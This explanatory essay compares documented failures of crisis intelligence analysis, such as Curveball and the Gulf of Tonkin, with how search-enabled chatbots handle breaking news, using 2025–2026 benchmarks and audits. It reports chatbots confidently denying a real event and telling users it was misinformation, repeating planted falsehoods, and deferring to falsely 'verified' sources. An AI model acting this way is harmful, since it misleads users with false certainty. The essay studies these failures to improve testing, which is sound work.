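# Summarizing events as they unfold: what crisis intelligence got wrong, whether language models repeat it, and how to test for it

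## What analysts and language models do while an event is still unfolding

Current intelligence is the analysis that intelligence services write during events for immediate use, as opposed to long-range estimates or later reviews. It usually covers an unfolding event, one where reports are still arriving and the main facts or outcome are unsettled. Official reviews have recorded for decades how this work goes wrong. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text. Since chatbots became able to search the web, members of the public have been asking these models the crisis analyst's question, "what is happening?"

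### Six reports in three hours

This invented case, which later sections also use, shows what the job involves. At 14:00 a fuel depot explodes in a port city near a disputed border. The governments on either side plan to resume talks about the border the following week. Six reports arrive in the three hours after the explosion.

| Report | Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10 | A resident, on social media | Video of smoke over the port; she writes that she heard a drone just before the blast |
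| 2 | 14:25 | A local news site | "Drone strike on fuel depot", with the resident's post as the only evidence |
| 3 | 14:50 | An international news agency | Local media report a drone strike; an unnamed hospital worker puts the dead at twelve |
| 4 | 15:20 | The country's defence ministry | The ministry is treating the explosion as an attack; it gives no grounds |
| 5 | 15:55 | The neighbouring government | It denies any part in the explosion and closes its airspace for twelve hours |
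| 6 | 16:50 | The city's fire chief | Four dead and eight in hospital; welders were working beside the tank that burned first; crews have found no drone parts but have not reached the centre of the site |

Suppose someone has to write one account at 15:00 and another at 17:00. At 15:00, three reports mention a drone, but all three trace back to one woman with a phone. By 17:00, the toll of twelve is a stale claim, meaning that earlier reports supported it and a later one has overturned it. The hospital worker may have counted the injured with the dead. The cause is still open, because the fire chief has not ruled out a drone and the ministry may know something it has not published.

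### The crisis desk and the retrieval system

*Crisis and Intelligence*, which Kitchens adapted from a 1984 talk, describes what human analysts do during a crisis. A fast-breaking situation produces a surge of cables, intelligence reports and news items just as policymakers urgently need to know what is going on and what may come next. Analysts sort this material and write situation reports, short accounts that supplement the regular daily publications. In some crises they also brief officials in person with maps and photographs. Their readers are top foreign affairs and defence officials who have to act, for example by moving forces, calling the neighbouring capital or making a statement.

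Before the Tet offensive of January 1968, when nearly 70,000 communist soldiers attacked more than a hundred South Vietnamese cities and towns, many senior officials had to make decisions faster than analysts could process the material, so they read more raw reports than they could absorb. Still, Thomas Fingar argues in the opening chapter of *Intelligence Analysis* (Fischhoff and Chauvin, 2011) that timely input often matters more than precise estimates, but that analysts must make clear what they do not know, what they have assumed, how confident they are and which alternatives they have set aside.

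A language model's training data end at its training cutoff, so it can learn what happened at the depot only through retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and gives them to the model. Suppose a user asks at 15:00 what happened at the port. The system first decides whether to search. If it doesn't, the model may describe an older explosion at the same port. If it does, the model writes one or more queries, and a search engine ranks pages, typically by how well they match the query and by signals such as recency and the site's reputation. The system copies the top pages, or passages from them, into the model's input, and the model answers from that text and what it learned in training. Many systems repeat these steps several times before answering.

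Each step can bias the result. A query for "drone strike port" will favour pages that contain the words "drone strike", and at 15:00 those pages are reports 2 and 3. The sources the model reads then seem to agree, partly because its own query selected them.

An analyst brings years of background to a shift and remembers what she wrote two hours ago. A language model's background knowledge stops at its training cutoff, and unless the product stores earlier conversations, it has no record in a new one of what it told another user at 15:00. It therefore has no reason to defend the earlier account and no opportunity to correct it.

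Analysts and language models also face different incentives. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, wrote an essay on analytic error, reprinted in Bruce (2016), *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. He wrote that the agency's working norms long favored volume, speed and conciseness, which encouraged overconfidence, and that analysts usually knew which conclusion the White House would welcome. A model has no career to protect, but its developers trained it on judgments about which answers are better. If the people or programs making those judgments preferred crisp answers to hedged ones, training could push the model toward overconfidence in much the same way.

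The desk has secret sources and can ask questions, for example by cabling the embassy or having someone find the fire chief. Its access is still incomplete. Kitchens notes that American embassy officers in Iran had no direct encounters with the country's religious leaders until March 1978, well into the unrest that brought down the Shah. A public chatbot reads the open web, except for pages that publishers block, and cannot telephone anyone. The desk sends its situation reports to a known list of officials and can send the same list a correction. A chatbot answers whoever asks, perhaps in different words each time, and the user who closed the window at 15:05 still believes that twelve people died.

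### Three failures and their names

Premature closure means settling on one account of an event, and no longer looking for others, before the evidence can distinguish between them. Analysts who write "drone strike" at 14:30 and then ask only who launched the drone have closed prematurely, even if a drone did hit the depot.

Source circularity means treating reports that come from one origin as if they confirmed one another. An account makes this mistake if it cites the resident, the news site and the agency as three sources for the drone.

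Mirror imaging means predicting or explaining another actor's behavior by assuming that the actor reasons as the observer would. "They would never attack a week before talks" is mirror imaging if the writer's only reason for believing it is that the writer would not attack then.

Much of the vocabulary for such errors came to intelligence work from psychology. According to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Richards Heuer led a unit at the agency in the 1970s that tried to apply social science methods to its problems. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote articles explaining experiments on human judgment to the agency's analysts, which he collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). Davis wrote about the same ideas as a practitioner, drawing partly on a course about intelligence successes and failures that he ran from 1983 to 1992. He uses "mirror imaging" as another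 name for what he calls the rationality bias, and his account of confirmation bias, the tendency to see supporting information more vividly than contrary information, covers much of premature closure. In the foreword to Heuer's book, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, traces the problem to analysts too often interpreting new information through their existing model of a situation when they should be using it to question the model. Source circularity is less clearly a psychological error, because it can happen to an open-minded reader who has no record of where each report came from.

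### What reviews written afterwards distort

The public learns about intelligence failures mostly from official reviews, which commissions and legislative committees write once the outcome is known. These bodies have access to documents and witnesses that nobody else does, but their position also distorts their reviews in two ways.

One is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students also read a sentence stating how the event had ended, which was false for most of them. Students who saw no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared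 with 57.2% among those told that the British had won, although the instructions asked for a judgment in light of the passage. Across six versions of the experiment with four endings each, announcing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The announced ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale, students who were given no ending rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28 for relevance. Those who believed that the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. This is the more worrying result for readers of official reviews, because a review consists largely of decisions about which reports mattered. A reviewer who knows that welding caused the depot fire will see report 2 as an obvious rumour,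 although at 14:25 it was the only news article available.

People tend to misremember their forecasts as closer to what they believe happened. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them without warning to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. An analyst who tells a commission a year later that she "always had doubts" may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

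Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success for the 1975 paper, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. A separate experiment, in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found a gap close to the original, with mean estimates of 60.7% under hindsight instructions and 49.5% under foresight instructions. But its participants also lowered their estimates when the instructions switched from hindsight to foresight, which Fischhoff's work had suggested people do badly. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that recalled expectations shifted toward the outcome, as in the Nixon study, while ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it had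 been went down. The shift in memory seems to be the more reliable finding. These results don't justify subtracting a fixed ten points from a commission's confidence, but a review that never reconstructs what information was available at each hour deserves some suspicion.

The other distortion comes from the choice of cases. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, points out that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside government, because it is rarely possible to prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Reviews therefore mostly cover failures. Suppose a desk settles early on the most likely explanation in a hundred crises and is right in ninety-five. Reviewers examine the five failures, find early settling in every one, and recommend that the desk stop doing it. They may be correct, but they can't know without also examining the ninety-five successes. Davis similarly observes from experience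 that an expert's fixed picture of how a country works produces satisfactory judgments most of the time but causes trouble when an event is exceptional.

### Betts on inevitable failure

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that intelligence failures are inevitable. He attributes the worst mistakes mostly to the officials who use intelligence, less often to analysts, and seldom to collectors of raw information. Officials "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", so better analysis cannot remove that source of error. He also identifies three obstacles to accurate analysis: the evidence is ambiguous, analysts hedge their judgments, and reforms weaken once the scandal that prompted them fades.

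Betts also argues that each of the remedies introduces a fault of its own. If analysts assume the worst every time, as an essay on E-International Relations summarises his reasoning, readers grow less sensitive to the real threat. An official devil's advocate, assigned to argue the contrary case, can lend weight to silly objections, or can teach colleagues to discount serious ones because the advocate is required to object. Merging agencies reduces duplication but also reduces competition between analysts, as Dujmovic (2007) notes in a review of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence*. Betts expects marginal gains from reform and thinks governments must learn to tolerate an occasional disaster.

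The argument shows that the rate of failure cannot reach zero, but it does much less to show that improvements can only be "marginal". Davis agrees that no amount of forewarning cures cognitive bias, but still thinks that structured methods, such as writing out rival hypotheses and checking each against the evidence, work as insurance on the issues that matter most. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) reopens the dispute by considering Betts's claim alongside the observation that accurate signals always exist somewhere in the system before a major failure.

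Even if Betts overstates his argument, it has two practical consequences. A wrong account does not prove that the method was bad, since an analyst can reason well and still be wrong, and a remedy needs testing for the errors it adds as well as those it removes. Some of the obstacles he describes look weaker for software, though ambiguous evidence is as ambiguous for a model as for anyone else. Nobody can replay the Iranian revolution for the same analysts under a different procedure, but a tester can run one model through the same six reports a thousand times, with and without the remedy.

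### One symptom, several causes

Even when reviewers agree on what human analysts got wrong, they can disagree about why. After the Shah fell, a House subcommittee blamed thin collection and policymakers whose faith in him skewed the intelligence they received. Kitchens calls the first charge not entirely fair, because the United States had plenty of accurate reporting on the riots. He puts more weight on officials' belief in the Shah's staying power and on events that moved too fast for everyone. More contacts among the opposition would address thin collection but not a fixed belief, which calls for someone with the standing to question it.

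The same problem is harder with models. At 17:00, a crisis desk and a chatbot might both still be reporting that a drone strike killed twelve people. Several offices may have spent an hour agreeing on the desk's sentence, and Davis describes how reluctant analysts become to reopen wording that took so much effort to settle. The chatbot doesn't negotiate its wording with colleagues. Its search engine may not yet have indexed the fire chief's statement, or the statement may have been in its input but outnumbered by older articles about a strike.

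For each documented failure of crisis analysis, a tester therefore needs to find out whether language models make the same error and, if so, whether they make it for the same reason. A devil's advocate might help the desk, but it would do little for a chatbot that never received report 6, because a model prompted to argue the other side would have only copies of the drone story to argue from. To check whether the search or the model is at fault, a tester can paste the fire chief's statement into the conversation and ask again. If the account changes, the search had failed to deliver the report. If the model still writes that a drone strike killed twelve, the fault is in how it weighs what it reads, which a better search engine won't fix.

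## Collecting the reports and judging what each is worth

A system can weigh the fire chief's statement only if it has searched for it. On 3 January 2026 at least one popular chatbot apparently answered a question about the day's biggest story without searching. That morning President Trump had announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A little before 9 a.m. in New York, journalists at the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. They used the free default versions because most people do, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation had caused the confusion. Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers, also denied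 the events. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, Gary Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, so reports of the capture were available online.

Wired attributed the error to training cutoffs (September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT) and called it "expected behavior". The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. In *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), the center reports asking ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, when it searched the web and answered correctly. Since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the center concluded that the product is inconsistent about when it searches. The evidence is one question asked twice, with far more coverage available by 5 January, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. But the training cutoff can't by itself explain why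 the answer changed, because the cutoff stayed the same.

Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so most products use a router that predicts whether a question needs a web search. Companies don't disclose how their routers work. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to spend less computation on the answer. A question about a sudden, astonishing event looks a lot like a hoax, so this kind of filter may fail most often when people most need current intelligence.

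Perplexity's answer, which CJR quotes, made things worse by telling users that any sensational claims they had seen probably came from misinformation. An officer on a crisis desk who hadn't read the morning's cables would say that she had nothing on the subject. There was in fact plenty of misinformation around. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, checked viral photographs of Maduro under armed guard and found that some were made with Google's AI tools (*Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*). The White House had confirmed the operation but had released no official picture of him in custody. The event was real but many of the pictures were fake, so anyone summarizing that morning had to judge the claim separately from the evidence people were posting for it.

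### What a search adds and where it goes wrong

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest measurement of how well AI systems with web search answer questions about same-day news. For fourteen days in February 2026, the researchers collected the top fifteen articles from each of six regional BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned each day's articles into 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service, 2,100 in all, about details such as a figure, a quotation or a place. The researchers put each day's questions to six systems at the same time, with web search on and the date stated in the prompt.

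Four systems got more than 90% right. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 on 95.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro managed 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On an earlier benchmark built from weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored roughly 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. This is a large improvement, though the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

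People don't normally give a chatbot five possible answers when they ask about an explosion, however. The researchers therefore ran one day's questions from April both with and without the options. Across 850 pairs, accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% without them. The strongest models lost the least (11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 13 for Grok 4) and GPT-4o mini lost the most (22 points), but the ranking stayed the same. The lower figure is the better guide to the accuracy a user gets. The researchers did not test people on the same questions, so we don't know how a person with a search engine would have scored.

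They also ran the US and Canada questions with search switched off. Accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. The models still did much better than the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because most news concerns new developments in familiar stories, which a model can often guess from background. This makes a missing search hard to notice. If the port in the example had a history of border incidents, a model that hadn't searched could still write a believable paragraph about the explosion.

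Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, with a majority vote deciding most cases. Retrieval problems accounted for 71.5% of the errors. In 38.8% the system had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had answered from a source on the same topic that gave different details. Misreading a correct source accounted for only 3.3%, and overriding the retrieved evidence with the model's own beliefs for 8.2%. These figures don't cleanly separate search failures from model failures, because the model writes the search queries and often chooses among the results. The scoring also treats the BBC article as the truth. When a Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews and an English trade site said 10–12%, a system that answered 10% got no credit, although the trade site may not be wrong. In a crisis, two decent sources often give different death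 tolls, so a tester can't establish what is true by picking one article in advance.

Those sailors also illustrate the worst regional result, which was for Hindi. Every system scored lowest on it, with a combined accuracy of 79.3% against 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. The problem was that Hindi questions often brought back English pages, even though the models read and write Hindi fluently. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, and nine of the ten most cited sites overall were mainly English. Arabic, Russian, Turkish and French questions came within 2.4 points of English, so working outside English doesn't by itself explain the gap. Part of it comes from the BBC's Hindi service running more local stories, which the systems find harder everywhere. An explosion in a provincial port is also a local story, at least for the first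 hour, so the same difficulty could affect early crisis summaries. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, where search engines may favor English pages.

The last experiment altered the questions so that each contained a subtle falsehood, and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". For example, one question about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe asked about the make-up of the group of six survivors, but the BBC article had described the nine victims, and one wrong option copied that description. The four systems tested scored 88–96% on the original US and Canada questions and 19–70% on the altered ones.

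| System | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, explains why scores in one column don't track scores in the others. Grok 4's searches often turned up the true facts even when it had missed the error in the question. Claude often detected a problem but still picked a wrong option. Detection may matter more to a reader, because a warning about the error is useful even when the rest of the answer is wrong. The test covered 100 questions per system, all in English and all built to deceive, so GPT-5's 19% doesn't predict its score on ordinary questions. But in a crisis people ask loaded questions without meaning to. At 17:00 plenty of people will ask who launched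 the drone that hit the port. A system that accepts that there was a drone will look for suspects and probably find some, since the neighbouring government has already issued a denial.

### Auditing whole answers

A system can get the detail right and still give a poor account. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45%, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major factual errors in 20%, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). Some answers still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. These assistants are now more than a year old, so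 the percentages are out of date. The difference between 45% faulty here and over 90% correct in the BBC test is due as much to the criteria as to progress, since the journalists here also judged sourcing, context and whether answers separated fact from opinion.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. In May 2026 it put 3,135 prompts about politics and current events to four models with web search available, and checked every verifiable claim in the answers. The share of answers with no false claims was 91.1% for GPT-5.5, 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 57.1% for Grok 4.3. Long answers have more chances to contain an error, so the error rate per claim is lower. Claude's answers contained about 17 claims each, and only 4.3% of those were false. The judge was also a language model with web access, and it tended to reject claims that human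 experts accepted. The experts didn't agree with each other very well either, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Two audits of how chatbots handle false stories seem to disagree. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 falsehoods that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. On average, the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the results below them. But the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in five months of questioning versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. For example, Grok and ChatGPT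 mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. NPR asked its questions in mid-July about stories that had begun circulating as early as the previous December. Full Fact asked just before it published each of its own fact checks, when a search would often have found little besides the false claim. When it asked again after publishing, many of the wrong answers had changed, and they often cited the new article. In the first hours of almost any crisis, questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce, and NPR quotes a researcher whose work suggests that AI tools err more under those conditions.

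Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which behaves differently from the ChatGPT people use, and that prompts with the image or video files would have been a fairer test than prompts with links to social media posts. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google retested after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time many of the fact checks were online. Both companies have released newer models since these audits. Anyone running a new test would have to ask early, as Full Fact did, to learn how the models handle unfolding events.

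### Two grades for every report

Once reports arrive, someone has to decide how far to trust each one. Intelligence services have the Admiralty code for this, which gives every report a letter rating its source and a number rating its content. The code began in British naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War, and NATO forces still use a modern version.

| Letter | The source is | Number | The content is |
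|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

The code keeps the two marks separate because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. An F or a 6 means "nobody knows yet", which is different from a bad mark. The resident who filmed the smoke at the depot would get an F, since no one has dealt with her before, and her report of a drone might get a 3. The neighbouring government would issue a denial whether or not it was guilty, so its denial deserves a 6 even from an analyst who thinks the government usually tells the truth. The fire chief might get a B, but the claims in his statement need separate numbers.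 His crews can count the dead, so his report of four dead is probably a 2. His remark that they have found no drone parts is just as credible, but it is weak evidence about the cause until they reach the centre of the site. A report can get a 1 only if other, independent sources confirm it, and copied reports don't count.

The best-known failure of grading concerns an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. The US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction described the case in its 2005 report. He had fled to Germany, where he told the intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trailers. Between early 2000 and September 2001, a branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred reports from him without seriously trying to establish whether he was truthful. The Germans wouldn't let American officers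 question him directly. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated as fact, largely on his word, that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claim to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. Curveball had made it up, and the CIA formally withdrew his reports in 2004.

Under the Admiralty code, Curveball should have been rated F in 2001, because nobody had vetted him. Analysts trusted his reports anyway because they contained a great deal of technical detail that fitted what the analysts already suspected. When satellite pictures showed a wall where the trailers were supposed to drive in and out, analysts explained it away as possibly a temporary structure meant to deceive them. The one American official who had met Curveball had misgivings about him, as did some CIA officers responsible for contacts with the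 German service, but their doubts did not change the published judgment. The code would not necessarily have prevented the error, since a rating is only as good as the vetting behind it, and the organisation that circulated the reports thought vetting was somebody else's job. But it would have made the lack of vetting visible, because every one of a hundred reports would have carried an F.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a report deserves a good number for credibility because its source has a good letter for reliability. In June 2025 a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard reports that the story was carried by the British newspaper The Telegraph, which it scores at 75 out of 100 for trustworthiness, and the Australian site News.com.au, which it scores at 100. A filter that admitted only reputable outlets would therefore not have excluded it. Cargolux,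 the airline involved, said its real-time tracking showed that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard argues that chatbots then repeated the claim because it had flooded the search results.

*NewsBench* makes this point more systematically. Besides checking claims, it scored the sources each answer cited by type (official record, scholarly work, news report, informal post and so on) and by whether a state controls the outlet. This score corresponds to the code's letter but not its number. Claude had the best average source score, 81.5 out of 100, but made at least one false claim in 41.1% of its answers. GPT-5.5 had the fewest false claims and a middling source score of 74.3. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but citing good outlets evidently doesn't guarantee a true answer.

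### How well models grade

Curveball's reports were persuasive because they sounded technical. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether technical-sounding claims also persuade language models. Each trial showed a model a workplace chat where four sources gave different estimates of some quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one example, most of the sources put it at about 82%, while an analyst said 49% and gave a 95% confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true value, of 48.97–49.03%. That interval is 0.06 points wide, which is impossible with the 2,400 people the researchers use as a sample size, because the range would be about four points wide.

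The researchers measured how far the model's own estimate moved toward the dissenting source:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

$\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the dissenter's figure and $c$ is the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model's estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means that it equals the dissenter's figure. In the example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious, then gave a final estimate of 52–55%, which gives a score between 0.82 and 0.91.

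When shown the claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, with nobody else agreeing with the dissenter, impossible statistics increased a claim's influence by about 74% as much as valid statistics did. When asked which source they would rely on most, the models chose the one with impossible numbers in 76–100% of cases, compared with 7–36% when the same source gave its figure with no support. Jargon from the wrong field earned little trust, so the models do check whether a report sounds like competent analysis, but they mostly don't check whether its numbers are possible. They also missed some flaws when reviewing a claim on its own, and found the p-value error in the marketing example between 0% and 23% of the time.

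Warnings helped less than one would hope. Telling the models to think critically did nothing. Telling them to verify the statistics, or giving them a checklist of the exact errors to look for, made some models trust the impossible numbers less, but they trusted valid ones less too. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, which seems a little too harsh on the better models, since they did tell good evidence from bad to some degree. When told to verify, Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its trust score by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by 0.05 for valid ones. With the checklist, GPT-5.4 lowered its score by 0.22 and 0.04. Other models got worse, such as Qwen 32B, which trusted the impossible numbers more when given the checklist. A crisis desk also couldn't write such a checklist, because it would have to know the errors in advance. The scenarios involve customer retention, advertising and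 disease rates, so we can only guess how far the results apply to casualty figures or missile counts.

Labels that mark a source as reliable can also mislead models. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then asked them again with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was wrong. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers the model had previously got right. In the five models where the researchers varied the wording, a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and a "verified" source the most. In most of the models, the source note also flipped more answers than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

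Agreeing with wrong sources and agreeing with wrong users may be two separate weaknesses. In three of the models, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked endorsement by a source. Removing it cut agreement with wrong sources by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points but had much less effect on agreement with wrong users. So a developer who trains a model to stop flattering its users may leave it just as likely to agree with a false web page.

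Trivia questions make deference look worse than it is, because the models already knew the answers and following the note was plainly a mistake. On the morning of 3 January 2026, ChatGPT's memory was wrong and the news sites were right, so it needed to defer more. A model needs some way to tell which case it is in. The date of the event is an obvious clue, because a model's memory deserves very little weight on anything after its training cutoff.

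### Choices for a builder

Someone building a system to summarize breaking events has to decide first whether it should search every time. The BBC test is strong evidence that it should, since search improved scores on same-day questions by 31 to 46 points. But searching adds cost and delay, and the results may be poor. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots gained real-time search, the share of NewsGuard's test prompts that they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Search doesn't explain all of this change, because, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out, developers had also updated the chatbots to decline less often. For a system devoted to current events, always searching seems clearly right. A general chatbot can reasonably keep a router that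 decides when to search, provided that answers written without searching state when the model's information ends and don't deny that something happened.

The system could also run two searches, one using the user's words ("drone strike port") and one that drops the user's assumption ("port explosion"). Suzgun and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but it is aimed directly at the failure they found.

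The Hindi result supports searching in the language of the place where the event happened. But Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, give a reason for caution. They asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims favorable to China. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Mistral's chatbot said in English that there was no credible evidence for a petition by millions of Taiwanese to impeach their president. Asked in Mandarin, it said the petition was real and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Ten claims is a small sample, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Still, local reporting is richer where the press is free, but it can be poorer than foreign reporting where the press isn't free. A builder can search in both languages and should then note in the account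 where the two sets of reports differ, since a story that appears in only one language needs further checking.

It may also help to limit which pages the model reads. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which models checked facts poorly even with web search and did better with evidence that people had selected. At 15:00 on the day of the explosion, though, nobody had selected any evidence. A fixed list of approved outlets is quicker to apply, but it would have left out the resident, who was the only witness, and admitted the story about the Chinese cargo plane. Publishers also affect which pages a model can read. The BBC restricts AI companies from collecting its pages, and in the February test Claude never cited it, GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers, and Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%.

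A single "verified" badge seems like a poor choice for reports a model will read, because it encourages the model to stop checking. Separate marks for source and content carry more information, and each can include a "can't judge" option. It isn't known whether models use two marks better than one badge, but a tester could easily find out by swapping the labels and keeping the reports the same. For readers, links alone are a weak guide to reliability. Across the six systems in the BBC test, how often a system cited sources was not reliably related to how often it was right. A doubtful grade belongs in the same sentence as the claim, because hurried readers will miss it further down. NPR recounts that Meta's chatbot, asked about a false story concerning Ukrainian soldiers in France, presented it as a French magazine's report and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no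 official confirmation.

Pradhan and Goley's results suggest having the model grade each report before it sees the others, and combining the graded reports in a separate step. The models would then check reports in the setting where they check best. Pradhan and Goley didn't try this, and a grader built this way might mark down the fire chief's report along with the rumour, because under the review prompt every model criticized every claim it saw, including all the valid ones.

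## Counting the independent sources behind the reports

Once reports are graded, someone has to combine them, and the result depends on how many separate observations lie behind them. North Vietnamese torpedo boats did not attack the American destroyers Maddox and Turner Joy in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964, but officials in Washington seemed to have plenty of evidence that they had. Sonar operators reported torpedoes, radar operators reported boats, and a few sailors reported seeing lights or torpedo wakes. American eavesdroppers had intercepted a message that looked like an order to attack and, later, one that looked like a North Vietnamese account of the battle. President Johnson announced air strikes on television that night, and three days later Congress gave him broad authority to use force in Vietnam.

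Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence (SIGINT) service, reconstructed the night from the intercepts in a classified 2001 article. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, restated his findings in reply to a critic. The warning of an attack rested on part of one intercepted message. A listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam read the message as an attack order, while the Navy's post at San Miguel in the Philippines read it as instructions for refuelling two torpedo boats. Three and a half hours after the warning, Phu Bai reported that the boats it had named couldn't have attacked anyone. At least one could not start its engines, and all three were involved in a tow to another port. NSA analysts then kept the warning but wrote that unidentified boats from a base some seventy miles away had made the attack.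 Hanyok found nothing in the intercepts to support this.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) describes how poor the ships' own evidence was. The night was stormy, and one important radar on each ship was out of order. Targets vanished and new ones appeared from the opposite direction. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who flew low over the destroyers for more than 90 minutes, saw no boats. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, came to think that the Maddox's sonar operators were hearing its own propellers echo off the rudder during sharp turns. He sent Washington a message that blamed freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" and urged a complete evaluation before any further action. Eighty minutes later he wrote that he was certain the first ambush had been real. The warning's effect on the crews is an inference, but they were expecting torpedo boats and had to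 interpret a great deal of ambiguous noise.

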